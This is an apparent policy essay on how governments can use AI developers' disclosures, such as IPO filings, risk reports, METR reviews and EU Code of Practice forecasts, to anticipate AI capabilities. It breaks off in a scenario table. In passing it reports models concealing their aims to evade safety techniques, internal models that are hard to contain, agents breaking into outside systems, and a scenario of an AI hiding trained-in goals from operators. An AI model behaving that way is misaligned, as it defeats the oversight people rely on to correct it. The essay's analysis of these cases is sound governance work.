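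A government can learn more from the narrower warnings. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. The company also warns that agents may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. Together, these warnings suggest that Anthropic's safety reports could become less reliable as its models improve.

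Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. A finance ministry can use this disclosure because governments would probably have to pay much of the cost that insurers couldn't cover.

The company also tells investors that more capable AI is essential to its business. As Mowshowitz reads the document, the core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the same document, the company warns that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. These statements are compatible, and they explain why a company might keep developing more capable AI while believing its own warnings.

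In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned that its statements about AI policy could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It fears selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) takes the passage from an Axios report and adds that Anthropic expects to continue its advocacy anyway.

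The company had already lost government business. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it rejected terms allowing any lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By June, according to Fortune (2026), the defence department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. Nolan reports that in August a district court found the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the department's "supply-chain risk" label. The dispute was about contract terms, so it is only indirect evidence that a candid forecast would bring similar punishment, though other developers may still draw that conclusion.

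Two statements on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) affect how much weight the filing deserves. One is the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy, so publication does not mean that a regulator has checked the claims about AI. The other describes an unusual control structure, in which the founders' company will hold 50.1 per cent of votes on most shareholder matters and an independent trust will generally choose a majority of the board. This should reduce outside shareholders' power to demand silence, but Anthropic still needs customers and capital.

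### What the public would need

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but neglects its risks to everyone else. He compares it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. He finds that Anthropic mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities they have stopped practising. His examples of missing harms include a doctor in Poland whose skills declined and a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged.

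Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would have to state who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The proposal has a starting point in law, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report on this at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

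The proposal has two weaknesses as a tool for anticipating future AI. Many harms in the register came from other organisations' systems, which one developer can say little about, and the register records harms that have already happened. A government team would also want the statement to cover the next two years, including which public services a coming model could overload and what the company does not know. A company might resist because of the legal risk. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and a second document would add more such statements.

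### Trade secrets and competition law

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information ends that protection. The results that would most improve an outside forecast, such as how a new training method performs at small scale, are often the ones a rival would most want. A developer can publish a model's test score without losing much, but explaining why it expects the next score to be higher may reveal the method.

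Competition law also discourages candour between companies, because those that tell one another about future products, or agree to delay them, risk an investigation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning exhaust emissions better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

A joint delay for safety would have the opposite purpose, and a competition authority might well accept it, but the companies could not be sure in advance. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will slow the development of its most capable models only if the whole industry does. Its lawyers have reason to fear the conversations needed to arrange that. An official who invites several developers to discuss their plans should therefore involve the competition authority first.

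### Evidence that reviewers saw and the public did not

Outside reviewers can compare a developer's public account with its private evidence. METR examined how Anthropic assessed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on an internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

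The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because of its models' limited abilities and less because of its safeguards. Examples the company had withheld from the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this case, at least, someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

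In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, METR had previously found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, METR accepted that the risk was low in mid-July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

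Outside evaluators' access has improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and it did so heavily in METR's November assessment of AI-driven research.

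METR could at least disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and list which kinds it could and could not discuss. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what it meant. A list of what is missing is still useful to officials, because it lets them request specific information instead of only suspecting that the company is hiding something.

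### Internal models and late incident reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes an internal model, known only as Model 2. In mid-July it was the company's most capable model, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. By November employees were describing a much larger gap. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

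The accounts are four months apart, so the gap may have widened, or the employees may have been judging it differently. Describing a secret model as too powerful to release also makes its developer look good. But officials can see the danger of relying on public models without knowing the exact gap. If the company's best model is six months ahead and METR's measure of task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the internal model could complete tasks about three times as long as the best public one. The six-month figure is an assumption, and only the developers can provide the actual one.

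News of failures also arrives late. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For up to three months, officials responsible for the portal could not look for other damage or warn other agencies. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

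Late disclosure does not prove that a company concealed something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

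The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for its model Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had been unaware of the January incident for about seven months, and might have remained so for longer if METR had not asked for records. A government that receives no incident reports cannot tell whether a company is hiding incidents or has failed to look for them.

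### Influence over the tests

Developers can also shape the measurements that outsiders rely on. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the FrontierMath test and obtained access to most of its problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only that December, when OpenAI announced a striking score for its model o3, and later apologised for not being more open.

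Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch held some back for its own checks. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 the following April, the model scored about 10 per cent, against the roughly 25 per cent that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had used a stronger version with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap was not proof of cheating. But a forecaster would have been wrong to treat OpenAI's score as independent or as a measurement of the released product.

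LM Arena ranks chatbots by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions of their models and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. LM Arena disputed parts of the analysis and said its rules were open to every developer.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even when no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above their true level. Meta entered a version tuned for conversation, which ranked far above the one it released to the public. Before using a score in a forecast, an official should ask who paid for the test, who had seen the questions, how many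 versions the company tried and whether the public can use the version that scored highest.

### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Employees can correct a company's public account, but those who own shares may lose money by doing so. State of AI reports that bankers discussed valuing Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. At that price, an employee who owned 0.001 per cent of the company would have $20 million in shares. If her public warning cut the valuation by 5 per cent, she would lose $1 million on paper.

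Contracts can also discourage staff from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It abandoned the practice after Vox reported it.

Some people speak publicly despite these incentives. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and still works there, agreed publicly the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk. He also said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

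An estimate of extinction risk is still a personal judgement, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than colleagues who remain. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful because other insiders could confirm or refute it. Officials should ask departing employees questions whose answers can be checked in the same way, such as which test the company skipped or which warning it overruled.

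Legal protection for people who speak out is patchy. US whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some protection to employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. US trade secrets law also gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

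California's SB 53 goes further. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a contractor, or an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming, might not qualify.

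### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers sometimes publish information that damages them. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents had worked without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists both among several lapses. Competitors and customers could not easily have discovered these lapses, so disclosing them is better evidence of candour than issuing a general warning about AI. Disclosure of the break-ins was less clearly voluntary, because Anthropic had to notify the affected organisations, and any of them could have gone public.

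Some information should stay secret for a time. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and told the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Publishing everything at once could have let attackers use the weaknesses before anyone repaired the affected systems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

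Companies often have both commercial and security reasons to withhold information, which makes their motives hard to judge. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it could speed up other developers, it protected its own lead, but it may also have slowed a dangerous race. An official can instead ask who received the information. The companies reported the cryptography findings to a government that could begin organising repairs, whereas in the Medicare case, the government that ran the portal went without the information for months.

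## Requiring developers to submit forecasts

A government can require developers to submit written forecasts of AI capabilities to a regulator. The clearest example is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025.

### What the EU Code asks for

The Code is voluntary. As the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, companies that sign it can show they comply with the AI Act by following it, while others have to prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

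The Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. It requires each company to keep a framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and reduces large-scale risks. Every framework must cover four risks: large-scale cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do.

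Measure 1.1 requires a company to estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a blank form for this estimate, with spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If a developer entered 4, 11 and 30 months for cyber attacks, it would be estimating a 10 per cent chance of passing its current tier within 4 months, a 50 per cent chance within 11 months and a 90 per cent chance within 30 months. A health ministry that needs 18 months to repair its hospital software could see that a model above the current tier would probably arrive before the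 repairs were finished. If the estimate assumed that a data centre would open in March, the ministry would also know to watch whether it opened on time.

Under the measure, the company forecasts when it will have such a model, whether or not it plans to release it. On a natural reading, that includes internal models, which matters because the strongest ones may never go on sale. OpenAI interprets its duties more narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, and covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight.

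The Code also requires a company to send the AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report must describe, in general terms, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. The report should also include any information that changes the overall risk, such as a scaling law that suggests a new way of improving models. The AI Office might therefore learn of a result like OpenAI's 2023 advance in reasoning models months before the public does.

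### Who sees the forecast

The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days after the company approves it. The office must follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets. The public gets at most a summary, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

One of the Code's recitals adds that the AI Office will treat information about future developments and business plans as "subject to change". This protection is reasonable, because without it a company that postponed a training run might look as if it had broken a promise, and its lawyers would advise it to file something vague. Although the recital does not excuse a company for filing a forecast it disbelieves, it makes it easy for a dishonest company to blame a wrong forecast on a change of plans, unless the regulator can find out what the company planned when it filed.

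OpenAI's public summary under the Code describes tiers for three of the four compulsory risks and gives no timeline estimates for any of them. This may be proper, because the full version may contain estimates that the company removed from the summary. But readers outside the company and the AI Office can't tell whether it made any. The AI Office could easily fix this by publishing a list of the companies that have filed estimates, without the numbers.

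The full documents may not be much better. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and most companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would accept. The study graded what the companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document would have scored badly, and most of the frameworks predate the Code. SaferAI also calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in the others' frameworks. A regulator that holds all the filings can apply the same idea to forecasts by telling each company which kinds of explanation it found useful in the others.

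### Different companies, different tiers

Each company writes its own tiers, so their forecasts describe different events. OpenAI's middle tier for cyber attacks includes a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". METR's example uses a model that succeeds half the time at security challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Either is a sensible warning level, but readers can infer little about one from a forecast date for the other. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers also use different methods, baselines and reporting formats in their tests for biological risks, so the AI Office has trouble comparing the results.

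A company also decides when its own model has reached a tier. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached one without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. That is a prudent safety policy, but it means that a company predicting when its model will reach a tier is partly predicting how cautious it will be. An official who later scored the forecast would have to rely on the company's own decision about whether the model had reached the tier.

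A model can also reach a company's highest tier. OpenAI's highest cyber tier closely matches the level that the company elsewhere calls "critical", which its Astra model reached in September 2026. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so the company must then define a new one before it can forecast when a model will reach it. OpenAI's public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and in it the company calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires tiers for all four compulsory risks, but the duty to forecast applies only to risks with tiers, so a company that is slow to define them also delays its forecast.

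### The proposal for a common pool

Asking every company the same questions would avoid most of these difficulties. The signatories' Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. On 27 March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the long-term panel of AI experts, briefed the Taskforce on the idea of having companies answer questions twice a year and pooling their answers anonymously. Signatories asked about the frequency and about how the exercise would relate to compliance.

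The Code partly settles the compliance question. A company may take pooled forecasts into account, but it must still give and justify its own estimate for its models. Joining the pool would therefore help a company comply, but would not be enough by itself.

The Code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if something important changes. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so twice a year seems like the minimum for forecasts about cyber attacks and AI research. That schedule would also match the six-month updates that companies must already provide for their best models.

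Accounts of later meetings do not mention the proposal. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), by CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, covers the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July. The AI Office spoke about monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company change its safety approach because a competitor has released something unsafe. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* gives the same agenda. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, in November the AI Act's scientific panel began planning its work on model evaluations and four groups of risks, and forecasting was not among the areas it discussed.

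Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the AI Office presented a review of technological developments that included the automation of AI research. In October the European Commission published a detailed reading of a different part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which explains who inside a company should be responsible for which risks and includes a checklist. A similar guide to Measure 1.1 could set common questions and specify how much explanation is enough.

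Someone would also have to read the forecasts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office's staff were excellent but few, and constantly busy with urgent deadlines. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI and think about what it meant for the Office, and they asked the Commission to create a technical foresight unit. Without one, the forecasts could go unread until after an accident.

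### What the American schemes ask for

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are disclosure laws, and neither requires developers to estimate when they will reach capabilities they do not yet have. According to Anthropic's introduction to its own compliance framework, SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. Those summaries can reveal something about unreleased models, but only about ones that already exist. As amended, the RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents.

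A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government's use of export controls had made the arrangement more like licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes questions about later models.

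| Scheme | What developers provide | Who receives it | Does it ask about future models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | Yes: an estimate for the next risk tier, and six-month development plans |
| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of risk from internal use | The public and the state's emergency services office | No, though the summaries can cover unreleased models |
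| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar documents, with faster incident reports | The public and a new office in the state's financial regulator | No |
| US access framework | The model itself, up to 30 days before release | The federal government | Not known |

Early access and forecasts serve different purposes. Testers who have a finished model for a month can learn what it does, which is much better evidence than a guess its developer made a year earlier. But a month is only long enough to delay a release or send out warnings, and far too short to repair a hospital network.

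### Pooling five forecasts

Suppose the AI Office asked five companies how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, at least one of them will have a model that can take control of a standard test network without human help. The network would resemble a hospital's, and an independent laboratory would run the test. The companies answer 15, 20, 30, 40 and 85 per cent.

The median, or middle answer, is 30 per cent. The mean is 38 per cent because the highest answer, 85 per cent, pulls it up. Statisticians often prefer the median when one answer might be a mistake or a boast. If the company that answered 85 had answered 65 instead, the mean would have fallen to 34 per cent and the median would have stayed the same.

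The median gives less protection when the company misreporting its forecast is near the middle. If the company that believes 40 per cent reports 20, the answers become 15, 20, 20, 30 and 85 per cent. The mean falls by 4 points, to 34 per cent, but the median falls by 10, to 20 per cent.

Ignoring the highest answer is a bigger problem. An unusual answer from an outside expert is often just an unusual opinion, but one from a developer may come from the only company that has already seen the relevant result. An official who received only the median would not know that one of the five developers thought the event very likely. The pooled result should therefore include the highest and lowest answers, and the AI Office should find out the reasons for any answer that is far from the rest.

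The exact question matters even more. Measure 1.1 asks each company about its own models. If the same five numbers were answers to that question, neither the median nor the mean would give the probability a health ministry needs, which is the chance that at least one company gets there. If the companies' progress were independent, that chance would be:

1 − (0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.15) = 0.96

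The companies' progress is not independent, because they use similar chips and methods and hire one another's staff. When companies tend to succeed or fail together, the figure is lower than 96 per cent, but it cannot be below 85 per cent if the most confident company has forecast its own progress correctly. A ministry that took the median of the five filings would plan for a 30 per cent risk, even though the companies' own forecasts imply a risk nearly three times as high.

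### The price of a false forecast

A regulator could score the forecasts later with the Brier score, the average squared error described earlier, and publish the results. In theory, this rewards honesty, but the penalty for a moderate lie is very small.

Take the company that believes the chance is 40 per cent. If it reports 40 and its belief is correct, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it reports 20, the expected score is (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.24 = 0.28. It loses only 0.04. Smaller lies cost even less, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance:

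| Reported, when the company believes 40% | Expected score | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2400 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.2425 | 0.0025 |
| 30% | 0.2500 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.2800 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.3300 | 0.09 |

A company will often look better for having lied about its forecast. If it thinks an event is 40 per cent likely but reports 20 per cent, and the event does not happen, it scores 0.04, where lower is better. An honest report would have scored 0.16. The lie worsens the company's score only if the event happens, which the company thinks is less likely than not.

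Suppose a company that reports more than 30 per cent has to pay for extra security tests costing €5 million. By reporting 20 per cent, the company saves €5 million and expects to lose 0.04 of a Brier point. To cancel that gain, the regulator would have to charge more than €125 million per point. At that rate, an honest company would owe €45 million if the event happened and €20 million if it did not, for an average of €30 million. The regulator could refund the average, but the company would still owe or receive a large sum depending on chance. The company could also still profit by reporting 29 per cent, which would add only about €1.5 million to its expected charges.

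These sums are invented, and a real company would also care about its reputation with the AI Office. But they suggest that a company's reported probability should not by itself trigger expensive duties, because that would give companies a financial reason to report low numbers. Test results and incidents are safer grounds for imposing duties, because companies have less freedom to choose them.

The AI Office should not assume that every false forecast is too low, because exaggeration can also pay.

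### Making honesty easier to check

Confidential filing helps most to discourage exaggeration, because a company gains little publicity from a forecast the public can't see. It also protects technical secrets and lets staff give specific reasons for their forecasts. It does very little to stop a company from understating its forecasts, because the regulator still reads them and may be the reader the company most wants to reassure.

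An audit is the better remedy for that. A company that expects a dangerous capability will usually act on that expectation by ordering computing power, assigning staff to new safeguards and choosing a release date. If it tells the AI Office that there is a 20 per cent chance of passing the tier by December, but it has budgeted for the next tier's security measures from October, an auditor can ask why. The explanation may be innocent, because good companies prepare for things they think unlikely, and internal targets are often more hopeful than anyone's honest forecast. Auditors should therefore look first for probabilities that staff wrote down for their own use.

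The Code gives the AI Office a starting point for requiring forecasts, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and be able to show them on request. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office also sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its legal powers took effect, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

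Those questions were about the past and its consequences, but the Office could also ask for a forecast, such as the probability that another model will break out in the next six months. Under the AI Act, if a developer gives misleading information in answer to a formal request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a large developer, that is a far stronger deterrent than 0.04 of a Brier point. The deterrent would work only if the Office could show that the company believed something else when it answered, which again requires access to internal records.

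If auditors can use written forecasts as evidence, managers may tell their staff to stop writing them down, and the company will then plan less well. The AI Office could reduce this risk by promising not to punish honest errors and by asking for internal estimates routinely, not only after an accident.

The Office can more easily check companies' forecasts against outside ones. If independent forecasters give 45 per cent and the companies' median is 30 per cent, the Office has reason to ask the companies about the gap. They may know of a failed training run, or they may be understating the probability. But agreeing with outsiders should not be enough to pass the check. Measure 1.1 lets companies use outside forecasts, so a company that wanted to reveal nothing could copy the published median, attach a page of general remarks and look well calibrated. The most useful part of a filing is whatever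 the company knows that would change an outsider's estimate, and the Office should ask for that directly.

Scoring is still worthwhile over several years, although it will identify careless forecasters sooner than dishonest ones. Suppose a company gives each of 16 separate events a 20 per cent chance. About three should happen if those forecasts are accurate. If the company privately believed the chance was 40 per cent each time, and was right, about six should happen. But an honest and accurate company would still see six or more happen about 8 per cent of the time by luck. AI results also tend to arrive together, so 16 forecasts provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would. Even honest forecasters can give probabilities that are much too low, as the experts in the 2022 tournament did.

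The AI Office could judge forecasts sooner by asking about nearer and more measurable events. Developers know most about roughly the next 18 months, so a filing might include the scores a company expects its best internal model to get on a fixed, secret test in six and 12 months. The Office would learn within a year which companies' forecasts to trust, and could then give more weight to those companies' estimates for rarer and more dangerous events.

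### How anonymous a small pool can be

The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few companies, removing names from the answers does not keep them well hidden. If the AI Office published the mean of 38 per cent from the five-company example, any participant could multiply it by five and subtract its own answer to get the total for the other four. The company that filed 85 per cent would learn that its rivals averaged about 26 per cent and could infer that it was probably ahead of them.

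Repeating the exercise twice a year makes this worse. If the mean of five companies' forecasts rose from 38 to 46 per cent between rounds and four of them had not changed their answers, the fifth must have raised its answer by 40 percentage points. Rivals who knew which company had just finished a large training run could probably guess which one it was. Written explanations are even easier to trace, since a single technical detail can identify the author.

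The leak could do more than cause embarrassment. A company that learned that a rival expected to reach the next tier by spring might hurry to get there first, and might cite the rival's progress as a reason to relax its own safeguards. The AI Office told the Taskforce in July that companies should invoke clauses allowing this only in exceptional circumstances, but publishing the pool of forecasts would give them more opportunities to try.

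Officials need the highest and lowest answers, but publishing them would reveal more to competitors than publishing the median alone. So the AI Office and the public should probably receive different versions. The Office would keep every answer with the company's name and reasons, and could brief a health ministry on the range without naming anyone. The public would get the median, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, some months later. Government officials need to know which company to contact when one out of five reports 85 per cent, although full anonymity, even from the Office, might encourage franker answers.

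## Building a set of scenarios

Even honest forecasts from developers leave open some questions that nobody can answer with much confidence, such as whether governments will cooperate on AI in 2030 or how far employers will trust AI agents to work alone. A scenario team picks a handful of these questions, works out which combinations of answers are consistent, and describes the most useful combinations in detail. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and runs foresight projects for departments, has done this twice for AI.

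### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. Its staff consulted over 70 experts from industry, universities and government. The follow-up report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains that the method combined workshops with morphological analysis, a technique for identifying which outcomes of several uncertain factors can occur together.

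The team first chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, which gives 32 (2⁵) combinations.

Next, the team checked whether each outcome could coexist with each outcome of the other factors. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four pairings of outcomes, so this takes 40 comparisons. If two outcomes cannot coexist, the team can drop the eight of the 32 combinations that contain both. The team ended up with 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

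The comparisons can show that a combination is incoherent, but not which of the 13 would be most useful to a ministry. Voters made that judgment, and they may prefer futures they already find easy to imagine.

### The 2026 set

The Office published its second set on 15 June 2026. It kept the method but made the effect on jobs a separate uncertainty, because in the first set it had confused how widely people use AI with how many workers AI replaces. It also scored each of the six uncertainties from 1 to 5, from the lowest plausible outcome for 2030 to the highest. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, but a team would need only 375 comparisons to check every pair of outcomes from different uncertainties.

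| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores follow three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and a market correction holds back growth. AI still writes nearly all code, but employers limit what it can do on its own, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but almost anyone can get it. Small firms benefit, but so do criminals, whose attacks generally outpace defences. Operators also occasionally lose control of their systems.

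In both middle scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a person a month. In Augmented Growth, the better of the two, serious accidents have led allied countries to agree safety standards, people still supervise most work, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply nearly everyone. Unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

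In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every mental task from 2029. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, and the public gets weaker ones that lag by about six months. The leading system has acquired goals in training and hides them well enough that its operators dismiss the warning signs.

Adding up the differences in scores is a rough way to check whether two scenarios are too alike. Out of a possible 24 points, Slow Burn and Take-Off differ by 17, while Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ by only 8. Every scenario in the table with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, so none of the five describes very capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this combination is possible, and it is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A department convinced by their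 argument would have to write that scenario itself.

### Leaving out policy and probability

The scenarios deliberately leave out any response from the UK government, so that a ministry testing a retraining scheme can see what would happen without it. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which published the first set, concedes that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. Most of the experts thought policy would be necessary to control the risks and secure the benefits, so the 2023 team left out any largely favourable future. The 2026 team added the Augmented Growth scenario for balance. Other governments do act in the scenarios, so readers can see how American or Chinese decisions would limit the UK's choices.

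The Office also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The scenarios overlap, too. The real 2030 could combine the open models of one scenario with the unemployment of another, or the world could move from one scenario to the next, so probabilities for the five would not need to add up to 100 per cent.

### A small example

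Suppose a health ministry wants to require hospitals to repair every serious software flaw within 30 days. It would pay for 200 specialists who can each repair five flaws a month, or 1,000 a month in total. The figures here and below are invented.

The ministry picks three uncertainties for 2029. AI agents may be able to work alone on cyber security for days or for months. The best agents may be restricted to the customers of two companies, or open for anyone to download. Hospitals may keep all their computer staff, or halve them and rely on agents. That makes eight combinations:

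| Agents work alone for | Access | Hospital staff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Restricted | Full | Choose: "Slow Progress" |
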